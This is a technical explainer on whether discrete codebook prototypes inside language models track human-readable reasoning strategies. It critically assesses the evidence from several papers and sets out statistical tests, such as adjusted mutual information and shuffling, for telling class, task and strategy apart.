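# Do learned discrete prototypes in a language model correspond to human-readable reasoning strategies?

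## What is a latent prototype, and what would make it a reasoning strategy?

A latent prototype is a learned vector that represents a group of similar states inside a neural network. Prototypes belong to a fixed list called a codebook. When the network processes a new input, it compares its internal state with the prototypes and either picks one or blends several. Sometimes a separate analysis tool makes the comparison afterwards. "Latent" means that the vectors are part of the network's internal computation and never appear in its text.

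Engineers first used codebooks for data compression, because sending the number of an entry takes fewer bits than sending the original signal. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, like codebooks because a person can count the entries, list the inputs that select each one, and give it a name. Some researchers go further and interpret recurring prototypes as reasoning strategies. For instance, *Fast Thinking for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attaches a codebook to a language model and describes what it learns as "reusable, class-consistent strategy prototypes". Whether this interpretation is right has to be tested by experiment, and the relevant experiments mostly use small open models and controlled tasks.

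### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word, a piece of a word or a single symbol. It turns every token into a vector and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. The hidden state is the vector that the model holds for a token at a given layer. Attention steps bring in information from other tokens, feed-forward steps transform the vector on the spot, and both add their result to what is already there. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update of one layer as

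$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

After the last layer the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for each possible next token.

Hidden states are hard to read directly. In Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models, the hidden state for each token is a vector of 512 and 1,024 unlabeled numbers, respectively. A single neuron also often responds to several unrelated things, a problem that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. A codebook reduces the vector to a single entry, such as "entry 37", which a person can at least look up.

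### Picking one prototype, or mixing them

Take a hidden state with only two numbers, $h = (2, 1)$, and a codebook with three prototypes: $c_1 = (2, 0)$, $c_2 = (1, 2)$ and $c_3 = (-1, 1)$.

Under hard selection the network picks the nearest prototype:

$$k^* = \operatorname{argmin}_k \lVert h - c_k \rVert.$$

The distances are 1, 1.41 and 3, so $c_1$ is closest and the network passes $(2, 0)$ to later layers instead of $(2, 1)$. This discards the original second number, so later layers have to get any useful information it held from elsewhere.

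Under soft mixing every prototype receives a weight, and the network passes on the weighted average. A common recipe is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. With squared distance as the score it reads

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-\lVert h - c_k \rVert^2 / \tau}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert h - c_j \rVert^2 / \tau}},$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, controls how evenly the weights spread. At $\tau = 1$ the example comes out like this:

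| Prototype | Distance from $h$ | Hard selection | Soft weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1 = (2, 0)$ | 1 | selected | 73.1% |
| $c_2 = (1, 2)$ | 1.41 | ignored | 26.9% |
| $c_3 = (-1, 1)$ | 3 | ignored | 0.02% |

The mixture is about $(1.73, 0.54)$, which keeps some of the second number. At $\tau = 0.25$ the weights sharpen to roughly 98% and 2%, close to hard selection. At $\tau = 5$ they flatten to 49%, 41% and 10%, and the codebook is hardly discrete. So under soft mixing, "prototype 2 is active" has no fixed meaning without a cut-off.

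For the same hidden state and codebook, the "active prototype" can also depend on the similarity measure, a design choice that has nothing to do with reasoning. Many attention-style modules score prototypes by the dot product (multiply matching numbers and add up), which gives $c_1$ and $c_2$ the same score of 4 here. Cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors, puts $c_1$ narrowly ahead at 0.89 to 0.80.

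Some systems combine the two rules. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) fit a codebook of 400 entries to a model's hidden states. During training, they sample one of the five closest entries with softmax probabilities, so that more of the codebook gets used. After training, they always choose the nearest entry.

Papers use different terms for a prototype and its index. *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (2023) uses "code-vector" for the prototype vector and "code" for its index, while many interpretability papers call the vector a "code".

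### How training puts the prototypes in place

Vector quantisation is the general name for replacing a vector with an entry from a codebook. The version that most later work builds on comes from van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. Their system, the VQ-VAE, has an encoder that turns an input into a vector $h$, a codebook that swaps $h$ for its nearest prototype, and a decoder that has to rebuild the input from the prototype. Training reduces a sum of three terms:

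$$L = \text{reconstruction error} + \lVert \operatorname{sg}[h] - c_{k^*} \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert h - \operatorname{sg}[c_{k^*}] \rVert^2.$$

The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, means that the training algorithm treats whatever is inside the brackets as a constant. The same squared distance can therefore appear twice and have different effects. With $h$ constant, the middle term moves the chosen prototype toward the hidden state. With the prototype constant, the last term (the commitment loss) moves the encoder's output toward the prototype. In the example, both squared distances equal 1. With $\beta = 0.25$, the value that van den Oord and colleagues used, training pulls $c_1$ upward from $(2, 0)$ toward $(2, 1)$, and pulls the encoder's output down toward $(2, 0)$ a quarter as hard. Without the commitment loss, the encoder's outputs can grow without limit and training can diverge, as *Unsupervised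 speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders* (2019) explains.

Networks learn by following gradients, which measure how a small change in one number affects the loss. Picking the nearest prototype is a discrete choice that a small change in $h$ usually doesn't alter, so the gradient is zero. The standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, copies the gradient at the decoder's input back to the encoder's output, as if $h$ had not been replaced. This is a crude approximation, but it works well enough in practice.

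Over many inputs, each prototype drifts toward the average of the states assigned to it. The loss contains no term for strategies or meaning. It rewards whatever grouping helps to rebuild the input, and that grouping also depends on the designers' other choices. When van den Oord and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE on recordings of 109 speakers, the rebuilt speech kept the words but changed the intonation. This is partly a discovery of content as distinct from voice, but the decoder also received the speaker's identity through a separate channel, so encoding it in the codebook would have done little to reduce the loss.

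### How a sparse autoencoder differs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also describes a hidden state by means of a learned list of vectors, but it keeps a strength for each one. Cunningham and colleagues compute a list of non-negative strengths $a_i$ from the hidden state and rebuild it as a weighted sum of dictionary entries, called features:

$$\hat{h} = \sum_i a_i f_i, \qquad L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i a_i.$$

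The penalty on the total strength pushes most of the $a_i$ to zero, so each reconstruction uses only a few features. The dictionary can hold many more features than the hidden state has dimensions.

Suppose the dictionary consists of $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The hidden state $(2, 1)$ is then exactly 2 parts of the first feature plus 1 part of the second, whereas hard selection discarded the second number. The total strength is 3. A single feature pointing along $(2, 1)$ could represent the same state with a strength of 2.24, which incurs a smaller penalty in training. If hidden states often point in that direction, training tends to give it its own entry. SAE features therefore reflect frequent directions in the data, which may not match anything a person has a word for. *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs for discovery, distinguishes features from concepts. It defines a concept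 as something that a natural-language description picks out, and counts a feature as interpretable only if its values track the presence or absence of a single concept.

Researchers usually train an SAE on a model whose weights stay frozen. Yu and colleagues also fit their codebook to an already trained model. Such a tool describes the model's states, and removing it leaves the model unchanged.

### Where the prototypes come from

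Other prototypes take part in training the language model itself, and they enter by three different routes.

A researcher can build a bottleneck into a model's layers. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) retrain existing models so that the output of an attention head or feed-forward block is replaced by the sum of the few prototypes most similar to it. The prototypes limit what a layer can add to the hidden state, but the hidden state from earlier layers still bypasses the bottleneck unchanged.

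The prototypes can also start out as labels for text. *CIRF* (Lee, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cuts written solutions at markers such as "Step 2", turns each step into a vector with a separate sentence-embedding model, and quantises those vectors. Each prototype becomes a new token, and the language model then learns to produce these tokens instead of the full written steps. The grouping happens before the language model is involved, so the prototypes at that stage capture similarity between sentences as measured by the embedding model.

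The remaining route is to add a module. The system of Zheng and colleagues, for example, mixes 512 prototypes into a few extra vectors, which it inserts partway through the model. The model may come to depend on these vectors, or they may have little effect on its output.

An active prototype therefore means something different in each design. It can be a restriction on a layer's output, a label the model has learned to write, or an extra input. Evidence that prototypes in one design affect the model doesn't show that prototypes in the others do.

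### Strategy, class and wording

The word "strategy" needs pinning down before anyone can test for it. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, define it as "the broad procedure used to generate a solution", and exclude wording and formatting. The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 makes a good example, because people have solved it in several ways. In the familiar schoolroom story the young Carl Friedrich Gauss adds the numbers in pairs while his classmates toil. (Brian Hayes, who collected more than a hundred versions for American Scientist's *Gauss's Day of Reckoning* (2006), found that the earliest account mentions neither these numbers nor the method.) Here are two strategies, each in two wordings:

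| | Plain wording | Formal wording |
|---|---|---|
| Term by term | Start with 1. Add 2 to get 3, add 3 to get 6, and carry on until 100 goes in. The total is 5,050. | Let $S_1 = 1$ and $S_k = S_{k-1} + k$. Then $S_2 = 3$, $S_3 = 6$, …, $S_{100} = 5{,}050$. |
| Pairing | Put 1 with 100, 2 with 99, and so on. That makes 50 pairs of 101, so the total is 5,050. | Since $k + (101 - k) = 101$ for $k = 1, \dots, 50$, we have $S = 50 \times 101 = 5{,}050$. |

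All four solutions share the problem class, the task, the question and the answer, so a prototype that is active on all four could track the class, the task or just the number 100. A prototype that is active only on the two formal solutions tracks wording. One that is active only on the two pairing solutions is a candidate for a reasoning strategy.

The prototype is only a candidate for pairing, because "101" appears in both pairing solutions and in neither of the others, so the prototype may represent that string instead. If it represents pairing, it should also be active on a solution to 3 + 7 + 11 + 15 + 19 + 23 + 27 that makes pairs of 30, with 15 left over, for a total of 105. A prototype for the string "101" should not be active there. The prototype could also be confused with one for multiplication. American Scientist describes a method that multiplies without forming pairs. It takes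 the average of the first and last numbers and multiplies by how many numbers there are, giving 100 × 50½.

The average method also raises the question of how finely to divide strategies. Folding the series in half, writing it twice in opposite directions and halving the result, and multiplying the average by the number of terms are algebraically equivalent, but Hayes treats them as different reasoning processes. The mathematics doesn't settle whether they are three strategies or three versions of one, and a codebook with few entries may merge methods that a larger one separates. Real solutions also mix strategies. Hayes found that anyone who starts adding the column digit by digit soon notices that the units column repeatedly contributes 45, and starts taking shortcuts. A researcher who tests for strategies has to decide which ones to list, and how finely to divide them, before looking at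 which prototypes are active.

### Four claims

Statements of the form "this prototype is a strategy" run together several claims, each of which says more about the model's reasoning than the one above it:

1. The prototype recurs: it becomes active on many inputs.
2. The prototype is class-consistent, meaning that it recurs on problems of one class more than chance predicts, or task-specific, meaning that it recurs within one task and is absent from other tasks or means something else there.
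3. The prototype is strategy-aligned: it follows the strategy when class, task and wording stay fixed.
4. The model uses the prototype: removing or replacing it changes the output in the way its interpretation predicts.

Recurrence is easy to achieve, whatever the prototypes stand for. If 400 entries have to cover 100,000 tokens, each gets 250 on average. Lee and colleagues use a clustering procedure that by construction gives every prototype an equal share of the assignment weight, so recurrence is largely built into their system. A recurring prototype can also be unrelated to class. For example, one that follows line breaks or common words would turn up in both algebra and calculus. Class-consistency has to be compared with chance, because a test at the usual 5% level would flag about 26 entries in a codebook of 512 even if none were related to class.

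Class-consistency doesn't imply strategy-alignment because class, vocabulary and strategy are correlated in ordinary data. Problems about logarithms, for example, contain the word "log" and also tend to call for the same few manipulations. If every series in a dataset comes with a pairing solution, a prototype for "series" and a prototype for "pairing" are active on exactly the same inputs, and no amount of such data will distinguish them. It helps to compare different solutions to the same problem, as in the table above, and then to look at the same strategy on other problems. Altabaa and Lafferty require both, since a prototype could separate the strategies perfectly within each problem but mean "pairing" on one problem and "term by term" on the next.

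A good strategy prototype might fail the test for class-consistency. Proof by induction, for example, is useful in number theory, combinatorics and program analysis, so a prototype that tracked induction faithfully could be spread evenly across all three. Researchers who screen for prototypes tied to a single class may discard the most general strategies.

Finally, strategy-alignment is a correlation, and the model may compute its answer some other way. Tamkin and colleagues note that seeing when one of their prototypes is active suggests a hypothesis about its role, which only an intervention can test. This concern is greater for a component added to a pretrained model. The model can already produce its answers without the component, so, as Altabaa and Lafferty point out, it can fit its training data just as well by ignoring the new variable. A model may also have memorised the answer 5,050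 and write a derivation around it. A prototype could then match the strategy in the written derivation without helping to find the answer.

A test of use therefore needs a specific prediction. Cunningham and colleagues give a small example from their SAE work. When they removed a feature that was active on apostrophes, the model's prediction of the letter "s" fell most, as expected from words like "let's". Pairing would need a more demanding test. If the pairing prototype were replaced with the term-by-term one, the model should start writing running totals and still arrive at 5,050. If it produced garbled text or a wrong total instead, the vector would evidently affect the model's output, but the result wouldn't support the name "pairing".

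## What is the evidence for class-consistent strategy prototypes?

Zheng and colleagues make the most direct claim in a September 2025 preprint, which presents a system named Latent Codebooks for Fast Thinking. Models that reason in text often write thousands of tokens before they answer, which is slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues try to get some of the benefit of this reasoning without the text by giving the model mixtures of prototypes that they interpret as strategies.

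The evidence reported for this interpretation consists of benchmark scores, a figure of prototype activations on problems from different classes, and a worked problem about logarithms. Nearly all of it comes from Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger models.

### How the system learns its prototypes

Training starts with hints written by a larger model, Qwen-Max, which acts as a teacher. Each hint describes how to solve a problem in a few sentences, without revealing the answer or any specific calculation. For competition mathematics, the instructions call for the problem type, the general method, the main steps and likely pitfalls. One sample hint identifies a geometry counting task, recommends finding the valid positions along each axis and multiplying the counts, and warns against counting anything twice. Separate instructions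 call for a more efficient strategy for problems the smaller model has already solved, and a different strategy for problems it got wrong.

Each hint names both the type of problem and the method, so training on the hints could produce prototypes that separate algebra from geometry even if no prototype represents a method.

The system reads from its codebook of $M = 512$ prototypes using $K$ further learned vectors, called queries. It scores every prototype against every query and applies soft mixing, which gives one weighted average of the prototypes per query. A small network called the refiner smooths these $K$ averages, which are then inserted into the language model at layer $L$ as "thinking tokens". The best values were $K = 48$ for olympiad mathematics, $K = 16$ for programming, and $L$ around 32 in a model with 36 layers. The system needs the hints only in training.

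The first stage of training runs for two epochs, or passes through the data, and trains the codebook. The second runs for three epochs and trains the codebook and refiner jointly with LoRA adapters, small matrices added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The adapters are added only at layer $L$ and later, so the earlier layers don't change. A separate component, GainRouter, sends some problems to a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length in text. GainRouter saves tokens but doesn't affect what the prototypes represent.

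### The accuracy gains are small

Zheng and colleagues test the system on AIME (an American competition with whole-number answers), OlympiadBench (olympiad-level problems) and HumanEval (164 short programming tasks), among others.

| Comparison | Codebook system | Alternative | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, against the unmodified model | 55.00% | 50.00% | 5.00 |
| OlympiadBench, against LoRA without a codebook | 25.00% | 24.12% | 0.88 |
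| OlympiadBench, against a codebook of 128 | 25.00% | 22.97% | 2.03 |
| HumanEval, against a codebook of 128 | 87.58% | 85.71% | 1.87 |

The AIME evaluation compares a trained system with one that had no extra training, so the gain could come from training of any kind. The gain may also rest on very few problems. An AIME exam has 15 questions, so a gap of 5 percentage points across four exams would be three questions.

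LoRA is a fairer comparison because it learns from the same concise hints. OlympiadBench has 792 test problems here, so the scores correspond to about 198 and 191 correct answers, a gap of 7. By the exact form of McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results like these, that gap would be significant at the 5% level only if one system succeeded where the other failed on at most nine problems, split eight to one. Two separately trained systems that fail three-quarters of a test would normally differ on far more, so the lead is probably not significant.

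The 25.00% is also the highest score in the researchers' comparisons of codebook sizes and numbers of thinking tokens. If they ran those comparisons on the test problems, choosing the best setting could explain a lead of this size.

The benefit may still be real, but a gain of a few problems is weak support for the idea that the model has acquired a library of strategies. Even a large gain would not show what the individual prototypes represent. Zheng and colleagues rely mainly on the activation figure to show that.

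### What the activation figure measures

The figure plots how active each prototype is on individual problems. Zheng and colleagues describe the peaks as sparse, consistent within a task, and in different regions for different tasks, such as algebra and derivatives. Three numbers accompany the plots. Let $a_m(x)$ be the activation of prototype $m$ on problem $x$, scaled so that the 512 activations sum to one.

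- **Top-10 mass** is the sum of the ten largest activations. The researchers take a value above $10/M$ as a sign of concentration.
- **Normalised entropy** measures how evenly the activations spread over the codebook:

$$H_n(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} a_m(x) \ln a_m(x).$$

$H_n$ is 1 when all prototypes are equally active and 0 when only one is active. The figure shows $1 - H_n$, so higher values mean that activity is concentrated in fewer prototypes.

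- **Overlap@10** is the share of the ten most active prototypes that two problems have in common. A value above 0 counts as recurrence.

The trouble with these thresholds is that almost anything passes them. Top-10 mass can't fall below $10/512 = 1.95\%$, because the ten largest of 512 numbers can't average less than all 512 do. It equals 1.95% only if every prototype has exactly the same weight. Likewise, normalised entropy is below 1 for any other set of weights. Invented activations make the point:

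| Invented activations | Top-10 mass | Normalised entropy | Average Overlap@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores for every problem | about 14% | about 0.92 | about 0.02 |
| The same ten prototypes, equally active on every problem | 100% | 0.37 | 1 |

The first row is a softmax over 512 scores drawn from a standard normal distribution. It is pure noise, yet its top-10 mass is seven times the threshold. Doubling the scores' standard deviation would raise that mass to nearly half. The second row describes a collapsed codebook, which responds identically to algebra, derivatives and everything else. It therefore carries no information about class, yet its results on all three measures are excellent.

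Top-10 mass and entropy could not reveal class-consistency in any case, because each looks at one problem at a time. Overlap@10 does compare problems, but zero is the wrong baseline. If two problems each activate ten prototypes at random, the chance that they share at least one is

$$1 - \binom{502}{10} \Big/ \binom{512}{10} \approx 18\%.$$

The average overlap across many random pairs is therefore about 0.02. A high overlap would be more informative, since random sets share three or more members in only about six in 10,000 pairs. But that calculation assumes that every prototype is equally likely to be active. Suppose five prototypes are among the top ten on every problem, perhaps because they respond to the instruction at the start of the prompt. Any two problems would then have an overlap of at least 0.5, even if they belonged to different classes. Evidence of class-consistency therefore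 requires the overlap within classes to exceed the overlap between classes by more than chance predicts.

Clusters of neighbouring peaks are partly a product of how Zheng and colleagues order the prototypes, even though the separate peaks look like the most persuasive part of the figure. A prototype's position in a codebook is arbitrary, so they arrange the horizontal axis by how strongly the prototypes' activations correlate. This places prototypes that tend to be active together next to each other.

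A codebook of 512 prototypes has 130,816 pairs, and roughly 40 of them would have a correlation above 0.7 by chance if activations on 20 problems were unrelated. Two problems with random top-ten sets would also share no prototypes 82% of the time, so most pairs of problems would have separate peaks by chance. Ordering the axis on one set of problems and plotting a different set would remove the first difficulty, and showing many problems from each class would help with the second.

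Even a real separation between tasks could come from differences in the prompts. Zheng and colleagues use different instructions for their three groups of benchmarks. The olympiad prompt addresses the model as an expert mathematician, while the programming prompt addresses it as a Python programmer and forbids comments. If the activations depend on the whole prompt, a prototype could separate the benchmarks by responding to the instructions alone.

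### The printed formula leaves out the problem

There is a more basic puzzle about the figure. Write $Q$ for the $K$ queries and $C$ for the 512 prototypes, each stacked as the rows of a matrix. Apart from scaling, the mixing step in the preprint is

$$T = \operatorname{softmax}(Q C^\top)\, C.$$

The queries and the prototypes are both learned in training and then shared by all inputs. Nothing in the formula depends on the problem.

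For example, the query $(1, 1)$ has dot products of 2, 3 and 0 with the three prototypes used earlier to illustrate soft mixing, $(2, 0)$, $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, 1)$. These give weights of 26%, 70.5% and 3.5% and a mixture of about $(1.19, 1.45)$. In the earlier example, the weights came from comparing the prototypes with a hidden state, so they could vary with the problem. Here the query is fixed, so the mixture is the same for a logarithm, a derivative or a question about geography.

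Read literally, the formula produces the same thinking tokens for every problem. The refiner wouldn't change this if those vectors are its only input. One could compute the $K$ vectors once after training, store them, delete the codebook, and get identical answers. The system would amount to a soft prompt, which is a fixed set of learned vectors that a model receives along with each input. The model wouldn't be selecting a strategy for each problem, although a soft prompt can still improve accuracy and can affect problems differently, because later layers combine the same vectors with different hidden states.

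The actual system may work differently. Zheng and colleagues explain that inserting the thinking tokens too early leaves them too little semantic context to specialise. That makes more sense if the tokens depend on the problem. For example, the queries might pass through the earlier layers alongside the problem, pick up information from it through attention, and only then reach the codebook. Then the $Q$ in the formula and the weights would both vary from problem to problem.

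The activation figure can't settle this unless it is clear how the researchers computed its "instance-wise" activations. The preprint has only one version, and its appendix gives training settings, prompts and a worked geometry problem but doesn't define those activations. If the formula is correct as printed, activations that differ between problems must come from some other calculation, such as comparing each problem's hidden state with the prototypes afterwards. The figure would then show which problems resemble which prototypes, but the model itself would not make that comparison. If the queries do depend on the problem, the figure may show the weights the system actually uses, and only the objections about chance and axis order would remain.

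Kayan and Zhang (2025), in *Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering for Large Language Models*, make a parallel claim with a formula that does include the problem. They run each training problem through Llama-3-8B twice, once with "Let's think step by step" and once without, and subtract one hidden state from the other. They group the differences with k-means, a clustering procedure, and call the centre of each cluster a reasoning prototype. For a new problem with hidden state $h$, they add to the model's state a multiple of

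$$v(h) = \sum_{j} \frac{h \cdot \mu_j}{\lVert \mu_j \rVert^2}\, \mu_j,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the $j$th prototype. With the plain prompt, this raises accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 68% to 78%. Adding one average difference vector to every problem gives 74%.

Still, their prototypes lie only 8 to 22 degrees apart, so a hidden state that points exactly along one of them has a projection at least 93% as large on each of the others. All the "strategies" receive similar weights unless the hidden state is nearly at right angles to the whole group, and the sum acts much like a single direction whose strength depends on the problem. This variation in strength could explain the advantage over the fixed average vector.

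To check whether the length of the prototypes matters, Kayan and Zhang rescale each to length one. They find no change in accuracy and conclude that direction is responsible. Like the threshold for top-10 mass, this check could have had only one result, because the formula divides by the squared length of $\mu_j$, which makes $v(h)$ the same whatever that length is.

### What removing the codebook can establish

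Zheng and colleagues also test their system with individual parts removed. In both mathematics and programming, removing the codebook lowers accuracy more than removing the refiner or the LoRA adapters does. The drop is especially large on AIME and OlympiadBench. They take this as support for their central claim that the codebook replaces long written reasoning with compact strategies.

The result is good evidence that the module contributes to the trained system's performance. But it provides no evidence about what any prototype means, because the experiment removes all 512 at once. If someone had labelled prototype 37 "algebra" and prototype 210 "derivatives", swapping the labels wouldn't change the accuracy after removal, so the experiment can't show which labelling is right. The result would also be the same if no label fitted and the thinking tokens were simply a useful soft prompt.

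Removing the codebook also removes $K$ extra vectors that the model can attend to, along with the trained parameters that produce them. If the researchers removed it after training, the adapters also lost an input they had learned to rely on, and the drop in accuracy would partly measure that disruption. A more informative comparison would keep $K$ vectors but train them directly, without a codebook. If accuracy did not drop, the prototypes would be unnecessary.

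Experiments on image models show why the content of such vectors needs a separate test. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tests four systems that generate latent tokens while reasoning about pictures, by replacing those tokens with uninformative ones, such as vectors of zeros. In every system, at least one such replacement left accuracy roughly unchanged. Those systems have no codebook of strategies, so the finding doesn't transfer directly, but it shows that a model trained to produce elaborate internal tokens can do about as well with uninformative ones.

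The comparison of codebook sizes is similarly limited as evidence. Accuracy rises between 128 and 512 prototypes and levels off at 1,024, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as evidence that 512 entries cover the dominant strategies. The gain is about 16 problems on OlympiadBench and 3 on HumanEval. A larger codebook also has more trainable parameters, and gains from adding parameters tend to level off whether or not they represent strategies.

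### The logarithm and the triangle

The strategy interpretation is easiest to picture in the researchers' logarithm example, where the model simplifies the logarithms and then telescopes. Telescoping means rewriting a sum or product so that neighbouring terms cancel. A simple case is

$$\log_{10}\tfrac{2}{1} + \log_{10}\tfrac{3}{2} + \dots + \log_{10}\tfrac{100}{99}.$$

Each term equals $\log_{10}(k+1) - \log_{10} k$, so everything cancels except $\log_{10} 100 - \log_{10} 1 = 2$. One could also combine the terms into the logarithm of a single product, $\frac{2}{1} \times \frac{3}{2} \times \dots \times \frac{100}{99}$, and cancel the fractions.

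*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of how many ways language models can solve a mathematics problem, distinguishes strategies by the key move that makes a problem solvable and ignores differences in algebraic manipulation. By that standard, the two solutions above probably use the same strategy, cancellation between neighbouring terms, and the rules for logarithms only set it up. A prototype for "simplify the logarithms" would then be a quite different finding from a prototype for "telescope", and one logarithm problem can't show which of the two has been found. Two other kinds of problem could. The sum $\frac{1}{1 \cdot 2} + \frac{1}{2 \cdot 3} + \dots + \frac{1}{99 \cdot 100}$ telescopes without logarithms, and solving $\log_2 x = 5$ needs logarithms but no telescoping.

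Telescoping is also a standard method for such problems, and a model without a codebook may well use it, so we can't tell from the written solution whether any prototype influenced it.

The appendix shows the two models' solutions to a geometry problem side by side. A right triangle $ABC$, with its right angle at $A$, has a hypotenuse of 38. Two points inside it, $K$ and $L$, satisfy $AK = AL = BK = CL = KL = 14$. The area of $BKLC$ is $n\sqrt{3}$ for a whole number $n$, and the task is to find $n$. The unmodified model outputs 168, and the codebook model outputs 104, which is correct.

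Both solutions begin by appealing to symmetry, placing $A$ at the origin, and trying the assumption that the two legs are equal. The unmodified model's solution then reaches a contradiction. The codebook model's solution keeps the assumption, which would make $KL$ about 13.4 instead of 14, until the point where the preprint omits the rest of the derivation and skips to the answer. The codebook model did better on this problem, but nothing in the visible text suggests that a better strategy was the reason.

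### A comparison with stronger controls

In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) later looked for strategies inside models using some of the controls missing here, but without a codebook. They had eight open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, each solve 3,800 problems from five sources. They then ran every solution through the model again and recorded how large the activations were in each part of the network and how strongly they influenced the model's prediction of its own text. Clustering these records separately for each model and source produced 225 clusters.

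In each of the 40 combinations of model and source, the clusters were more compact than all 200 random groupings of the same sizes. This shows that the clusters aren't random, but not what they contain. Top-10 mass and Overlap@10 lack this kind of comparison.

Most clusters didn't follow a single topic. In the two sources of competition problems, only one of 86 clusters drew more than 70% of its members from one topic. Across all five sources, 37% of clusters did, but about half of those came from GSM8K, where every problem has the same topic label. When the researchers clustered the words of the solutions instead, 82% of clusters followed a topic. Zheng and colleagues' system learns its prototypes from written hints that name the problem type, so any class consistency in those prototypes may come from the text.

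Goudarzi and colleagues also asked the models to solve the same problem by different approaches, and separately gave them paraphrases of the original problem. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, different approaches landed in different clusters on 64% of problems, while 72% of paraphrases stayed in the original cluster. The first figure is a share of problems and the second is a share of individual paraphrases. But each of the 50 problems had two paraphrases, so the 28 paraphrases that changed cluster came from at most 28 problems, or 56%. By the same calculation, changing the approach changed the cluster on more problems than paraphrasing could have in seven of the eight models. The exception is Mistral-7B, where more than half of the paraphrases changed cluster.

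This is better evidence than the activation figure that the model groups solutions internally by approach. But the clusters are of whole solutions, and a cluster could reflect something that merely accompanies an approach. Asking for a different method can change a solution's length and layout as well as its reasoning, and length and layout may also affect the average size of the activations.

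## How can one tell whether a prototype follows the class, the task or the strategy?

Class, task and strategy tend to be correlated in ordinary collections of problems. To tell which one a prototype follows, a researcher needs a set of problems in which the three vary separately, and a test of whether prototypes depend on a label more than chance predicts.

### Testing whether a codebook depends on a label

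Suppose a researcher has 100 algebra problems and 100 combinatorics problems and wants to know whether a codebook of 512 prototypes distinguishes the two classes.

The first step is to record which prototypes are active on each problem. A solution has hundreds of tokens, each with its own hidden state, so the researcher needs a rule for combining them, such as taking the prototype that the most tokens select. The researcher has to choose this rule before looking at the labels, because trying several rules and keeping the best can produce a match by chance. Each problem should also count as one observation. The tokens of one solution all share a subject, so counting them as independent observations would make a coincidence on a single problem look like strong evidence.

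The next step is a table with a row for each prototype, a column for each class, and the number of problems in each cell. Let $p(k, c)$ be the share of problems that have main prototype $k$ and class $c$. The mutual information

$$I(K; C) = \sum_{k,c} p(k,c) \log_2 \frac{p(k,c)}{p(k)\,p(c)}$$

measures how much knowing the prototype reduces uncertainty about the class. With two equally common classes, it ranges from 0 bits, when the prototype is uninformative, to 1 bit, when it always identifies the class.

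Raw mutual information has a serious flaw here, which is that it grows with the size of the codebook. If 200 problems land on 512 prototypes at random, about 166 prototypes get at least one problem, and about 136 of those get exactly one. A prototype with a single problem is "pure" by default. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, describe the extreme case: an algorithm that puts every object in a group of its own gets the highest possible score, whatever the true labels are. For 200 problems assigned at random, the average works out as follows:

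| Prototypes | Average mutual information from random assignment |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 bits |
| 32 | 0.13 bits |
| 512 | 0.83 bits |

A researcher who reported 0.83 bits out of a possible 1 would seem to have found an excellent set of class prototypes.

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) removes this advantage. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, define it as

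$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I(K; C) - E[I]}{M - E[I]},$$

where $E[I]$ is the average mutual information over all random assignments that keep the same number of problems per prototype and per class, and $M$ is an upper limit. An AMI of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and random groupings stay close to 0 however many groups there are. scikit-learn's *Adjustment for chance in clustering performance evaluation* demonstrates this with 1,000 items in ten classes and between 2 and 100 random clusters. AMI also suits strategies that are rare in the data. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2016), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, recommend it over the main alternative, the adjusted Rand index, when the reference groups are unbalanced and some are small.

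Vinh and colleagues offer several versions of the upper limit $M$, and the choice affects the score. Suppose the 200 problems use eight prototypes with 25 problems each, four only for algebra and four only for combinatorics, so the prototype always determines the class. The entropy of the prototypes is 3 bits and the entropy of the classes is 1 bit, so AMI is 0.33 if $M$ is the larger entropy, 0.49 if it is the arithmetic mean, and 0.57 if it is the geometric mean. Jerdee and colleagues argue for dividing by the entropy of the reference labels alone. They pair this with a different correction for chance, but using that entropy as $M$ in the formula above gives a score of 1. That score makes more sense here, because the definition of class-consistency allows a class to have several prototypes.

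### Shuffling, and testing hundreds of prototypes

AMI corrects for the average effect of chance, but a small positive value could still be due to chance. To check this, the researcher shuffles the class labels among the problems, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. If $b$ of $B$ shuffles give a score at least as high as the real labels do, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$.

This tests the codebook as a whole. To find which prototypes are responsible, the researcher has to test each one by comparing how often it is active in each class. With 512 tests, some will look significant by chance. A common remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank $r$ at which the p-value is no more than $0.05\,r/m$, and accepts every result up to that rank as significant. This aims to keep false findings to about 5% of those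 accepted. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, applied it to tests in 208 combinations of model, layer and SAE, and 178 remained significant.

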